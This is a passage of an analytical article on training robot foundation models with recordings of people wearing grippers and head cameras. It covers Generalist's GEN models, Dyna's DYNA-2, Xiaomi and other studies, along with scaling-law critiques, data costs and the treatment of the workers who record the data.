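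5. They post-train it on about an hour of data from a real robot doing the chosen task. The model has to learn the task and the robot's body at the same time.

The third step depends on describing movements in a way that suits both people and robots. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), a paper from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi about a similar model, describes each arm movement as a change from the gripper's current position and angle. "Forward three centimeters" then means the same thing for a person's pincers and for any robot's gripper, and a conventional controller can work out the robot's joint angles. This removes much of the embodiment gap, but some remains because a robot's elbow may not fit where a person's did.

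Generalist AI says wearable capture also produces faster movements, because people touch the objects directly and don't have a teleoperator's delay or limited view.

Recording 10,000 hours of data a week takes 250 people working 40 hours each. Matching that by teleoperation would also take 250 robots. Generalist's claimed pace is believable, since its dataset grew from 270,000 hours in November to more than 500,000 in April, or about 11,000 hours a week. The company has described the dataset's contents less consistently. In November it said the data came from "data collection devices and robots," but in April it said it had pretrained both GEN-0 and GEN-1 without any robot data.

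The pincers can't do most of what a human hand can. A person wearing them can't demonstrate how five fingers roll a pen or work a small button through a hole, and the pincers don't record anything about balance or walking. Generalist doesn't think this matters much. Its July 2026 post *Towards Machines with a Thousand Hands*, about running GEN-1 with many different grippers and tools, argued that five-fingered hands will be "one tool among many." If that is right, wearable data could end the data shortage without much strengthening the case for humanoids.

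### The scaling law behind GEN-0

Generalist's most important evidence for its November claim was a scaling law. The company pretrained models on different portions of its dataset, post-trained each of them on 16 sets of tasks, and measured how well they predicted a person's next movement. The error fell along a curve of this form:

L(D) = (D_c / D)^α

- D is the size of the pretraining dataset, counted in recorded movements.
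- L(D) is the error on a given task after post-training. It measures how far the model's predicted movements are from the real ones in recordings that the engineers kept out of training.
- D_c is a constant that the engineers fit to each task. It is the dataset size at which the formula gives an error of exactly 1, so at the same α a harder task has a larger D_c.
- α determines how quickly the error falls as the dataset grows.

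Doubling the data multiplies the error by 2^(−α), whatever D_c is. If α were 0.3, a value chosen here for illustration, each doubling would cut the error by 19 percent, and halving the error would take about ten times as much data. Starting from 270,000 hours, Generalist would need 2.7 million, which would take almost five years at 10,000 hours a week. Halving the error would take four times as much data if α were 0.5, and about 1,000 times as much if it were 0.1.

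A law like this lets a company estimate what a given improvement will cost before paying for the recordings. Generalist AI says it already uses such estimates in discussions with partners, for example to predict how well a model would handle clothes after a billion recorded movements. But the formula lets the error fall toward zero, which can't happen in practice. People sort laundry differently, so even a perfect model couldn't predict every movement, and the error must level off above zero.

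The law also weakens the heading about data, because if the error keeps falling as D grows, the amount of data still limits the model. Generalist had instead shown that it could acquire more data at a steady rate and predict the gain. That is a big change from the situation Goldberg described, in which teleoperation could never catch up, but it doesn't end the shortage.

Lower prediction error doesn't guarantee that a robot will finish a task, so Generalist also tested its models on real robots, with evaluators who didn't know which model they were watching. More pretraining also raised the success rate in these tests. The best results, up to 99 percent in some cases, came from combining the whole pretraining dataset with more than 550 hours of task-specific data. Success rates were lower with only 5.6 hours of such data. GEN-0 could therefore be reliable, but only after a lot of recording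 for the specific task.

### Small models and poor data

More data helped only when the model was large enough. On a task missing from its training data, a version of GEN-0 with 1 billion parameters soon stopped improving, while versions with 6 and 7 billion continued to improve. Generalist compares this to the "ossification" that researchers had previously seen in much smaller language models. A laboratory that tested only a small model could conclude that extra recordings were useless.

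The company also wrote that "data quality and diversity matters more than sheer volume." It had compared eight pretraining datasets from three outside partners, some focused on specific tasks and others in which people could do anything they liked. On tasks that require dexterity, the error with the worst dataset was about 5 percent higher than with the best. At an α of 0.3, closing that gap by volume alone would take about 16 percent more data.

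When Generalist added variety by combining two collections from one partner, the model predicted movements less accurately than with either collection alone. It scored better on a second measure, which penalizes proposing movements unlike any that people made. The comparison shows that the choice of recordings matters, but it doesn't support the stronger claim about volume, since Generalist didn't publish the sizes of the eight datasets.

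### GEN-1's success rates

In April 2026, Generalist announced GEN-1, a model trained on more than 500,000 hours of data. The company reported an average success rate of 99 percent across three tasks, compared with 64 percent for GEN-0 and 19 percent for a model with no pretraining. GEN-1 used about an hour of robot data for each task.

| Task | No pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuums | 2% | 50% | 99% |
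| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |
| Average | 19% | 64% | 99% |

The jump from 19 to 64 percent is good evidence that wearable data helps, because the first two columns compare GEN-0 with a version trained without the recordings. The cause of the jump from 64 to 99 percent is less clear. The dataset nearly doubled, which at an α of 0.3 would cut the prediction error by only 17 percent, yet failures fell from 36 in 100 to one. Generalist AI also credits new training methods, corrections from people, robot practice that let it learn from its own attempts, and changes to how the model runs. These probably account for much of the improvement.

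GEN-1 folds a box in 12.1 seconds, or about 300 boxes an hour. The true hourly figure would be lower, since the 12.1 seconds excludes fetching a flat box and putting the finished one aside. At a 99 percent success rate, about three in 300 boxes would fail each hour, or 24 in an eight-hour shift. If a person needs a minute to fix each failure, one worker could look after up to 20 such robots. At Nomagic's minimum of 99.9 percent, each robot would have two or three failures a shift.

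GEN-0 took about 34 seconds a box and folded 81 percent of them correctly, which works out to 86 good boxes an hour. GEN-1 folded 295 good boxes an hour, mostly because the robot worked 2.8 times as fast. GEN-1 can also work faster than the people who demonstrated the task, partly because it practiced on its own.

Generalist published videos of long runs without a mistake, including folding more than 200 boxes and packing 1,800 blocks. A robot with a true success rate of 99 percent would produce a streak of 200 about once every 650 attempts, or a little over two hours of box folding, so the box video is consistent with 99 percent but isn't evidence of a higher rate. The block video is more impressive, because a streak of 1,800 would be practically impossible at 99 percent. It implies a rate of at least 99.8 percent, though packing blocks is one of the simplest tasks in the set.

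Generalist chose all these tasks and acknowledged that others it had tried did not reach 99 percent. *This Week in Robotic Learning (TWIRL) #2*, an issue of a newsletter on robot research, asked whether nearly all the attempted tasks had reached that level or only a fifth of them. That proportion would be better evidence of how general GEN-1 is than another long video. The newsletter also found only one direct comparison with a rival, in box folding, which GEN-1 won clearly. Generalist's robot folded 86 T-shirts in a row, but a model from Physical Intelligence had folded varied laundry in an unfamiliar home, which the newsletter considered probably the more impressive result.

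### One demonstration for GEN-1.5

An hour of robot data is little by the field's standards, but someone still has to record it and engineers have to retrain the model. GEN-1.5, from August 2026, can sometimes skip both steps. Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* describes tests on ten short tasks, such as opening a jar, working a zipper and taking money out of a wallet. After a single demonstration lasting 3 to 12 seconds, the robot succeeded in 59 percent of attempts on average.

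GEN-1.5 has a 30-second memory, which normally holds what the robot has just seen and done. To teach it a task, a person performs the task once with a pair of handheld grippers, and the recording is put into that memory as if it had just happened. The model then continues from there. It has to infer the person's goal and achieve it even when an object, such as a jar, is in a different place. Its parameters don't change, so the robot can no longer do the task once the demonstration is out of its memory.

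Engineers can get a longer-lasting result by retraining the model slightly. Ten training steps on five minutes of data, or about 50 demonstrations, raised average success to 83 percent. Earlier models often needed tens of thousands of steps. The ten steps changed the model's parameters by less than 0.15 percent, which suggests that it already had most of the skill.

The 59 percent surprised Generalist because nobody had trained the model to learn this way. Its pretraining data contained only continuous stretches of people's work, never an example followed by a sudden cut to a new attempt. The company isn't sure why the model can do this, but one possible explanation is that work is repetitive. Someone who fills 50 bags does nearly the same thing every few seconds, so a model will predict the next movement better if it uses how the person filled the last bag. A demonstration in the model's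 memory would resemble the previous round of the same job.

Language models developed a similar ability with GPT-3, which scored an average of about 45 percent across many tasks after one example. Ted Xiao, who previously worked on robot models at Google DeepMind, said in 华尔街见闻's *Gen1.5 模型带来重要进展* that learning from one demonstration is the field's "holy grail" and that GEN-1.5 is the best attempt at it so far.

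The short memory limits what people can teach this way. It holds two 12-second demonstrations and six seconds of what is happening now. Generalist did get the robot to do two tasks in a row, unzipping a pouch and then taking out the money, but a recipe or a full load of laundry wouldn't fit.

Nvidia, which has invested in Generalist, has reported similar results with a competing model. *英伟达发布GR00T 2机器人基础模型* (Yi, 2026) describes tests of GR00T 2 on 50 tasks that were new to the robot. The model succeeded 40 percent of the time without any demonstrations and 95 percent of the time after five, which took less than three minutes to record. In another test, a robot arm trained only on handheld-gripper demonstrations succeeded in assembling a toy truck 60 percent of the time. The two companies used different tasks, so the scores don't show which model is better, but Nvidia's results make it less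 likely that Generalist's result is a fluke.

### Behavior that nobody asked for

GEN-1.5 also does things that nobody taught it. After engineers trained it to sweep a block into a bowl with a brush, it did the same with a banana. With a dustpan, it lifted the block and tipped it into the bowl. Generalist searched its recordings for anyone using a dustpan this way and found no close match.

In another test, a sheet of paper covered the bowl. The robot removed the paper, put the block in the bowl and sometimes put the paper back. Conventional automation lacks this kind of flexibility, which could reduce how often a person has to step in.

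This improvisation can also be a fault. Models trained only to put one block in one bowl sometimes sorted several blocks by color instead, which would ruin an order in a warehouse that ships mixed sets. When Generalist released GEN-1, it warned that unplanned behavior can be a liability and that a robot must also recognize what it should not do. The company found that GEN-1.5 improvised more when it had less training on a task. Customers may therefore have to give up some flexibility to get consistent behavior. The success rates also don't measure how often a robot does something harmful while completing its task.

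### Outside tests and customers

Nearly all the evidence about these models comes from Generalist. The Robot Report's *Generalist introduces GEN-1 general-purpose model for physical AI* (2026) attributed the performance figures to the company and didn't test them. The closest thing to a public trial came in March 2026, when GEN-0 ran a live demonstration throughout the opening hours of an Nvidia conference. Generalist AI's *The Real Breakthrough Behind Our GTC Demo* stresses that the team had only a few days to prepare the demonstration. Visitors could see the robot work for hours outside the laboratory, but the company had picked the task.

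There is also little evidence of commercial use. Generalist gave unnamed partners early access to GEN-1 in April. Two months later, the company's *Accelerating the next phase of physical AI* described "data from real businesses" as part of a cycle that was beginning to improve its models. Neither announcement named a paying customer. Elite Robots has publicized its work with Generalist, but it supplies robot arms and has an interest in endorsing the model because it hopes to sell hardware alongside it.

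A factory owner would want to know how many boxes a robot arm folds in a month, how often someone has to help it, and what that costs. Agility has had to disclose at least some of this information about its Digit robot. Generalist is private and has not had to, so its claim that GEN-1 has reached "commercial viability" is based on success rates rather than sales.

The robots in Generalist's main tests are also stationary arms at a bench. According to the research firm Sacra, the company buys ordinary robot arms and designed GEN-1 to run on some partly humanoid machines too. If a pair of bench arms can fold boxes at this rate, a customer who only needs boxes folded has little reason to pay for a robot with legs.

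### Xiaomi's test of the same method

Outsiders can't easily check Generalist's models, but Xiaomi has tested the method. In July 2026, its robotics team described a model pretrained on more than 100,000 hours (about 11 years) of recordings from handheld grippers and head-level cameras. An AI model labeled all the recordings in about two weeks by describing how the scene changed in each short segment. Xiaomi's co-founder Lin Bin has personally invested in Generalist.

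Xiaomi's best experiment used about 20,000 of those hours. The team pretrained the same 5-billion-parameter model on different shares of the data, then post-trained every version in the same way with recordings from real robots. It tested them on four household jobs, including putting away shoes and tidying a sofa, in rooms and with objects that were new to the robot. Only the amount of gripper data varied, so the experiment isolates the effect of that data better than Generalist's comparison of GEN-0 with GEN-1.

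| Gripper recordings | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 26% |
| 2,500 hours | 53% |
| 10,000 hours | 69% |
| 20,000 hours | 75% |

Recordings made without a robot nearly tripled the robot's success rate. The effect was largest for the shoes, where the model without gripper data failed every time and the one trained on 20,000 hours of it succeeded in 75 percent of attempts. With all 20,000 hours, success also rose with model size, from 61 percent at about 2.6 billion parameters to 79 percent at about 10.5 billion. In tests of prediction error, however, the amount of data mattered more than model size, and *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* calls data volume "the primary bottleneck."

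That is nearly the opposite of Generalist's heading, though Xiaomi uses the same method. The two statements are compatible if Generalist meant that companies now know how to get more data, and Xiaomi meant that its models would still benefit from more. Xiaomi also still relies on robots. It used more than 7,200 hours of its own robot recordings in post-training, while Generalist used about an hour per task, but Xiaomi wanted a model that could do many jobs in unfamiliar homes without further training.

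Xiaomi's model still needed several hours of examples to learn a new job. The team used 36 hours of recordings in total to teach it four jobs, including loading laundry and refilling a printer. It succeeded in 30 of 40 trials, while π0.5, a leading model from Physical Intelligence, succeeded in 16. These jobs are harder than folding a box at a bench because the robot has to open a washing machine or handle limp sheets of paper.

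On RoboDojo, a demanding set of 42 simulated tasks, Xiaomi's model had the best average score of the robot models in the paper, but it succeeded in only 14 percent of attempts. Yi reports that Anthropic's general-purpose model Claude Fable 5.2 has since scored 64.9 percent on RoboDojo's two-armed tasks. The scores may not cover the same tasks, but they suggest that reasoning learned from text and images could make up for some missing physical data. However, general-purpose models are slow. GPT-6 Astra took 18.56 seconds for a single decision in a similar test, while GEN-1.5 produces 100 movement commands a second.

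Xiaomi's success rates also allow a rough estimate of how much data a home robot would need. As the data increases from 2,500 to 20,000 hours, the failure rate falls from 47 to 25 percent, closely fitting a power law with an exponent of 0.3. If that trend continued, 100,000 hours would give a success rate of about 85 percent, and a million hours 92 percent. Reaching 99 percent in unfamiliar homes would take roughly 900 million hours, or about 100,000 data-years.

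The match with Goldberg's number is a coincidence, and a curve based on three points is unreliable when extrapolated this far. Better models or more varied recordings could change the slope. But the estimate explains how Goldberg and Generalist can both be partly right, since GEN-1 reached 99 percent only on fixed tasks at a bench.

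## Dyna Robotics and video of people at work

Generalist AI's workers wear pincers, so their recordings already resemble a robot's movements. Dyna Robotics, a company in Redwood City, California, instead uses video that people film from their own point of view while they cook, tidy and fold with bare hands. In August 2026 it introduced DYNA-2, a world-action model pretrained on more than a million hours (about 114 years) of this video and no robot recordings. "Action data is scarce, but video is everywhere," co-founder Jason Ma said in the company's announcement (Dyna Robotics, 2026).

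Dyna trains models and also sells robots. Those running its previous model, DYNA-1, already work in hotels, restaurants and laundromats, so Dyna has more contact with paying customers than most companies that make such claims.

### From a head camera to a gripper

Since video contains no motor commands, software has to estimate the movements. Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *EgoScale*, a study led by Nvidia, describe one way to do this, and Dyna's approach is similar:

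1. Software estimates how the camera moved from frame to frame and locates 21 points on each hand, including the wrist and finger joints.
2. It combines the two estimates to find where the wrist was in the room. In symbols, W = CH, where C is the camera's position and angle in the room and H is the wrist's position and angle as seen from the camera. Without this step, a person who turned their head would seem to have moved their hand.
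3. As in Xiaomi's method, it describes each movement relative to where the wrist started, as ΔW = W₀⁻¹W.
4. It converts the fingers' pose into a command for the robot. A two-fingered gripper mainly needs to know whether the hand is closing. For a robot hand with many joints, the software looks for joint angles that match the person's fingers without exceeding the robot's limits.
5. Engineers pretrain a model on the resulting pairs of images and movements.
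6. They post-train it on a small number of recordings from the robot that will do the job.

The labels are estimates, and they are least accurate when an object hides the fingers. Rick Zhuang of Nvidia told Shao (*In the Race for Robot Training Data*, 2026) that recognizing an activity is different from understanding exactly how a hand grips a tool, and that people still need to check the difficult cases.

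Video doesn't record force either. In NPR's *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (2026), an employee of an Indian data company says that a robot that has learned to pick up steel plates can squeeze hard without damaging them, but the same grip could smash a ceramic plate.

As a world-action model, DYNA-2 can also learn from video that has no movement labels. To measure how much this helps, Dyna kept the labeled video at 50,000 hours and added up to 50,000 hours of unlabeled video. According to Dyna's technical report, the model's error in predicting robot movements fell by about two-thirds, while its error on human movements rose slightly. Learning how scenes change apparently helped the model cross the embodiment gap.

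### A thousandfold increase in data

Dyna pretrained the model on four datasets, from 1,000 to 1,000,000 hours of video. Each contained all the smaller ones and had the same mix of sources, so a change in the type of video can't explain the results. The company measured each version's prediction error on 100 hours of human video kept out of training and on recordings of 39 robot tasks. It then post-trained each version on 14 tasks, with at most ten hours of robot data per task, and ran it on real robots, which were pairs of arms with grippers or five-fingered hands and a partly humanoid prototype.

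| Hours of human video | Error on human movements | Error on robot movements | Average score on 14 tasks | Turning a lockbox key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.062 | 0.180 | 20% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 0.057 | 0.174 | 28% | 0% |
| 100,000 | 0.056 | 0.124 | 45% | 0% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.054 | 0.117 | 53% | 90% |

The error on human movements follows a scaling law of the same form as Generalist's:

L(D) = 0.0691 · D^(−0.0184)

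Here D is the number of hours and L is the average squared difference between the predicted and actual movements. Ten times as much data cuts this error by 4 percent, and the full thousandfold increase cuts it by 12 percent. At that rate, no realistic amount of video would halve the error.

The error on robot movements fell by 35 percent, but nearly four-fifths of the improvement came between 10,000 and 100,000 hours. This is hard to reconcile with Dyna's claim that robot performance improves "smoothly and predictably with every added hour."

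The average score on real robots more than doubled, but the key task accounts for most of the gain from the last tenfold increase, from 100,000 to a million hours. If the average weights all tasks equally, that task added 6.4 of the 8 points. The other 13 tasks averaged about 48 percent with 100,000 hours and 50 percent with a million. Five of the 14 tasks scored best with less than a million hours.

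Dyna's announcement highlights a rise in success from 20 percent to between 80 and 90 percent on "high-precision manufacturing tasks." That figure comes from a single task, according to topicqueue's newsletter issue *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames*, which compares the announcement with the technical report. topicqueue also points out that Dyna designed and scored the tests itself and has not released the model. But 27 of the 39 robot tasks come from a public dataset, so other laboratories could repeat part of the experiment with their own models.

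### How a small drop in error can turn a key

A model can go from never turning a key to nearly always turning it while its prediction error barely changes, partly because some of the error comes from people doing the same thing in different ways, which more data can't remove. If such differences accounted for 0.050 of the error, the part that training can reduce would have fallen from 0.012 to 0.004, or by two-thirds.

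The average also gives little weight to the moments that decide whether a task succeeds. Most of a recording shows the hand moving through empty space, where an error of a centimeter does no harm. But a robot putting a key into a narrow slot will fail every time if it is usually three millimeters off, and may nearly always succeed if it is usually half a millimeter off. That improvement hardly changes the average. Dyna's results fit this explanation, because the share of predictions that came very close to the person's actual movement rose by about half.

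Long tasks magnify small improvements too. If a job has 20 steps and the robot has a 90 percent chance of completing each one, it finishes the job 12 percent of the time. At 99 percent per step, it finishes 82 percent of the time.

The scaling law is therefore less useful to an investor than it looks. The formula gave no indication that the key task would suddenly become possible between 100,000 and a million hours. Dyna says its next goal is ten million hours, which might make several more tasks possible or none.

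Dyna also reports that at a customer's site neither model had seen, 87 percent of DYNA-2's work met the customer's quality standard, compared with 46 percent of DYNA-1's. Both models passed nearly every time at Dyna's own premises. This is an impressive result for the new design, but it doesn't show the value of a larger dataset, because Dyna trained the two models on matching data for the comparison.

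### HumanScale's comparison with robot data

If robot recordings teach a model much more per hour, a million hours of human video might be a poor substitute for a smaller robot dataset. *HumanScale* (Ma, Bi et al., 2026) tested this by pretraining the same world-action model on 5,000 hours of either human video or robot data. The researchers chose the human video for variety from a large public collection and took the robot data from many existing datasets and types of robot.

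The researchers then post-trained both versions on the same 1,500 recordings from AgiBot World, 100 for each of 15 tasks. They measured how well each version predicted a robot's movements in new recordings of those tasks and of 25 tasks not included in post-training.

| Pretraining | Error on the 15 familiar tasks | Error on the 25 new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond ordinary video | About 0.0103 | About 0.0268 |
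| 5,000 hours of robot data | 0.0071 | 0.0254 |
| 100 hours of human video | 0.0080 | 0.0234 |
| 5,000 hours of human video | 0.0067 | 0.0204 |

Human video and robot data were almost equally good on familiar tasks, but on new tasks human video gave an error about 20 percent lower than the same amount of robot data. Adding more robot data hardly helped on new tasks, where 100 hours of human video did better than 5,000 hours of robot recordings.

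The paper's abstract gives larger numbers. It attributes a 24 percent lower error, and success rates 52.5 and 90 points higher on real robots, to using human video instead of the same amount of robot data. The detailed results show that all three figures compare human video with no robot or human pretraining. With human video, a real robot succeeded in 92.5 percent of attempts with familiar objects and 90 percent with new ones, compared with 40 percent and zero without either kind of pretraining. The researchers didn't test the version pretrained on robot data in these trials, so the claim that human video beats robot data depends on prediction error alone. DYNA-2's key task shows that prediction error and success can be only loosely connected.

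Variety probably explains most of the difference. Robots in laboratories repeat a limited set of tasks in front of the same few backgrounds, while people film themselves in kitchens, workshops and gardens. People also work faster, and 100 hours of human video contained about 45,000 separate movements or short tasks, compared with 8,000 in 100 hours of robot data. A robot dataset with equally varied scenes might do just as well, but recording it would require taking robots to thousands of places.

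Ma and colleagues conclude that human video is better suited to pretraining and robot data to post-training. Their own models still depended on robot data in post-training.

### Results from other laboratories

Several groups have found that more human video helps. Zheng and colleagues pretrained a model on 20,854 hours of it and tested the model on tasks that are difficult for robot fingers, such as separating one card from a deck and drawing liquid into a syringe. The average success rate was 54 percent higher than without pretraining. The human video became considerably more useful when they added only four hours of robot recordings, matched with about 50 hours of people doing the same tasks in front of the same cameras. This suggests that closing the embodiment gap takes a lot of robot data if a model learns from that alone, but fairly little once it has learned from people.

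*GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (2026) kept the robot data fixed and increased the human video to 7,831 hours in four steps. Success on four real tasks improved at every step. According to topicqueue, the Chinese retailer JD found the same pattern with up to 53,000 hours. These results make it unlikely that Dyna's basic finding is a fluke, although most of the groups tested their own models.

The gains get more expensive, however. In simulated tests, *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) found that the success rate follows the formula

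SR = a + b · log₁₀ H

where H is the number of hours of human video, and a and b are constants fitted to the results. Every tenfold increase in video adds the same number of percentage points, b, so each gain requires ten times as much data as the last. The formula must also stop working at some point, because success can't exceed 100 percent.

### Accurate hands and wrong objects

In *What 30,000 Hours of Ego-centric Video Does Not Teach*, Dong, Bagchi and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at what models learn from this kind of data. They trained a video model on between 300 and 30,000 hours of video of people handling objects. The model had to predict what would happen next from a first frame and the person's movements. They then compared the outlines of the hands and objects in the predicted video with those in the real one.

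With more data, the model became good at showing hands but remained much worse at showing what they did to objects. In one example, two hands folding a sheet of paper end up almost exactly where they should, but the paper has the wrong shape throughout.

When the researchers gave the model a simple drawing of the person's skeleton in each frame, it produced more accurate hands with 1,000 hours of training video than with 30,000 hours and no drawing. Changing the training method to concentrate on the objects improved the results for them, but a large gap remained.

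This is a serious problem for using such a model as a simulator, because a robot that practices on inaccurately simulated paper will learn the wrong behavior. It matters less for a policy like DYNA-2, which doesn't rely on its predicted video when it controls a robot. The robot can look at the real paper and adjust. Still, the study is a reason to doubt that video alone will teach a model how cloth, paper and liquids behave. Conventional simulators also struggle with these materials.

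### Robots that have to balance

Most of these experiments used robots that stayed in one place. Zheng and colleagues' main robot had wheels, and they kept its base and torso still. The tasks in HumanScale included placing a cup and sorting fruit, which don't require walking. A two-legged humanoid has to keep its balance as it bends for a box, and a head camera shows very little of how the wearer's legs and back move.

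*λ0* (2026), a paper from the Chinese technology company Alibaba, addresses this problem. The researchers recorded 500 hours of people carrying, cleaning and tidying in homes, shops and offices. The participants wore body trackers and a camera at the same height as the camera on the robot, a Unitree G1.

The researchers had to adapt the recordings because the G1 is smaller than most adults and has different proportions, so its hands can miss their targets when it copies a person's movement. They rescaled the movements to the robot's height, corrected its pose and then adjusted its commands over several rounds of trial runs. They also erased the people's forearms from the video and inserted computer-generated robot arms. In a test on 50 tasks, correcting the pose and adjusting the commands reduced the average error in hand position from 17 to 3.8 centimeters. That is still less precise than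 the one to three centimeters that Holson considers necessary for folding towels, so the robot needs further training and has to correct itself as it works.

The policy first learned hand movements from public egocentric datasets, then whole-body movements from the 500 hours, and finally the specific tasks from robot demonstrations. SONIC, the controller trained on motion capture, turned the policy's outputs into stable movements, so the policy didn't have to learn balance from scratch. The researchers tested versions with and without each kind of human data on four tasks, including moving a box and putting a chair in place.

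| Human data used before the robot demonstrations | Successes in 40 trials | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 15% |
| Hand movements only | 9 | 22.5% |
| Whole-body recordings only | 20 | 50% |
| Both | 25 | 62.5% |

Human data clearly helps a walking robot, but most of the improvement came from whole-body recordings, which require trackers as well as a camera. Adding ordinary hand data alone produced only three more successes, which could easily be chance. Video collections like Dyna's may therefore be less useful for two-legged humanoids than for arms on a bench or a wheeled base, unless software becomes much better at inferring how the wearer's body moved.

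The average progress score rose by about four points with each of the last two doublings of the whole-body dataset, reaching 80 percent with all 500 hours. This dataset is tiny compared with Dyna's, so there is plenty of room to add to it.

The paper also compares the labor needed to collect each kind of data for two tasks, closing a laptop and pulling a curtain. A human demonstration took 33 seconds of labor, and a teleoperated one took 141, counting both operators. With just under two hours of labor each, 200 human demonstrations gave a score of 53 percent and 50 robot demonstrations gave 60 percent. Human data therefore had no advantage per hour of labor on these tasks. Its advantage is that people can record it anywhere, without a robot.

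### What a million hours costs

Companies can now get raw video very quickly. Memories.ai, a startup in San Francisco, told Shao that people using its platform recorded more than a million hours in the first month of testing, as much as DYNA-2's training set. JD plans to collect 10 million hours in two years with the help of up to 600,000 people, according to Yi Yuqin's article *一小时10元，她把自己卖给机器人* (2026). In South Korea, Jo Byeori's *피지컬 AI 학습비 낮출 '1인칭 영상' 가공 경쟁 본격화* (2026) reports that one American customer asks the video-analysis company Twelve Labs to process at least 7.3 million hours a year.

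Preparing the video costs more than filming it. An industry expert quoted in EconoTimes' *Robot Data Vendors Face High Processing Costs and Resale Limits* (2026) estimated that an hour of video costs about 100 yuan ($15) to film and another 500 to 700 yuan to prepare. At those rates, a million hours would cost between $88 million and $118 million. Ordinary recordings are cheaper, selling for 100 to 300 yuan an hour according to Yi Yuqin, or $15 million to $44 million for a million hours. A company like Figure, which has more than $2 billion in cash, could afford either amount, but a small startup would struggle to.

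Investors are also funding the sellers. *Humyn Labs raises $47M* (Dotson, 2026) reports that Humyn Labs, founded in early 2026, raised $47 million in November, including $21 million in debt. The company has up to 200,000 hours of household video. The Chinese brokerage Zheshang Securities expects the market for egocentric data to reach about 103 billion yuan ($15 billion) in 2030, more than investors put into humanoid startups in the first eleven months of 2026. Yi Yuqin cautions that nobody has reliable figures even for current data purchases, and that sellers of ordinary recordings may end up competing on price.

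Buyers increasingly want varied video. Shawn Shen, the head of Memories.ai, said customers ask for more kinds of workplaces, tasks and camera angles, including views from the wrist.

### Who wears the cameras

Pay for recording varies widely. The table combines figures from NPR, Yi Yuqin, Humanoid.guide's *Gig Workforce Emerges to Train Humanoid Robots* and PetaPixel's *People Are Wearing Cameras While Cleaning to Teach AI* (2026).

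| Who records | Pay for recording |
|---|---|
| A packer at a textile factory in Karur, India | None reported, on a wage of $90 a month |
| Sewing workers at a Chinese clothing factory | 10 yuan ($1.47) an hour on top of wages |
| People using a platform that grew out of AgiBot | 20 yuan ($2.94) per usable hour, or up to 45 yuan ($6.60) with bonuses |
| Contractors for Micro1 in more than 50 countries | About $15 an hour |
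| A gig worker in Los Angeles | $80 for two hours of footage |

The hourly rates can overstate what people earn. The platform connected to AgiBot pays only for video that passes its checks, and renting the camera costs 19 to 39 yuan a day. Someone who recorded two usable hours at the basic rate could keep as little as one yuan after the rental fee. The Los Angeles worker, by contrast, told reporters that the chores needed doing anyway.

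People who film at home usually know what they have agreed to, but factory workers may not. The packer in Karur had worn a camera three times, but learned what it was for only when NPR's reporter explained it. Astha Kapoor, who studies technology's effects on people at India's Aapti Institute, called the practice "exploitation of labor." Thousands of Indian factory workers have worn such cameras, according to DW's *India's workers train AI that may replace them* (2026), and many fear surveillance and losing their jobs. Even when an employer asks for permission, a worker who depends on the wage may not feel free to refuse.

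The cameras also film people who never agreed to take part, such as coworkers, passersby and family members. Buyers could require sellers to blur faces and show proof of consent, but a developer that buys a million hours of video can't easily check how each factory treated its workers. Some sellers also have other uses for personal data. Humyn Labs, for example, supplies a collection of 120,000 faces for facial recognition.

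Robots may not replace the workers in Karur soon. Kapoor and Ravi Shankar, whose company Objectways collects data there, both expect robots to cost more than people in India for now. The packer works about nine hours a day, six days a week, so the pay works out to roughly 40 cents an hour. Even the lowest estimate above for running Agility's Digit, $3.29 an hour, is about eight times that.
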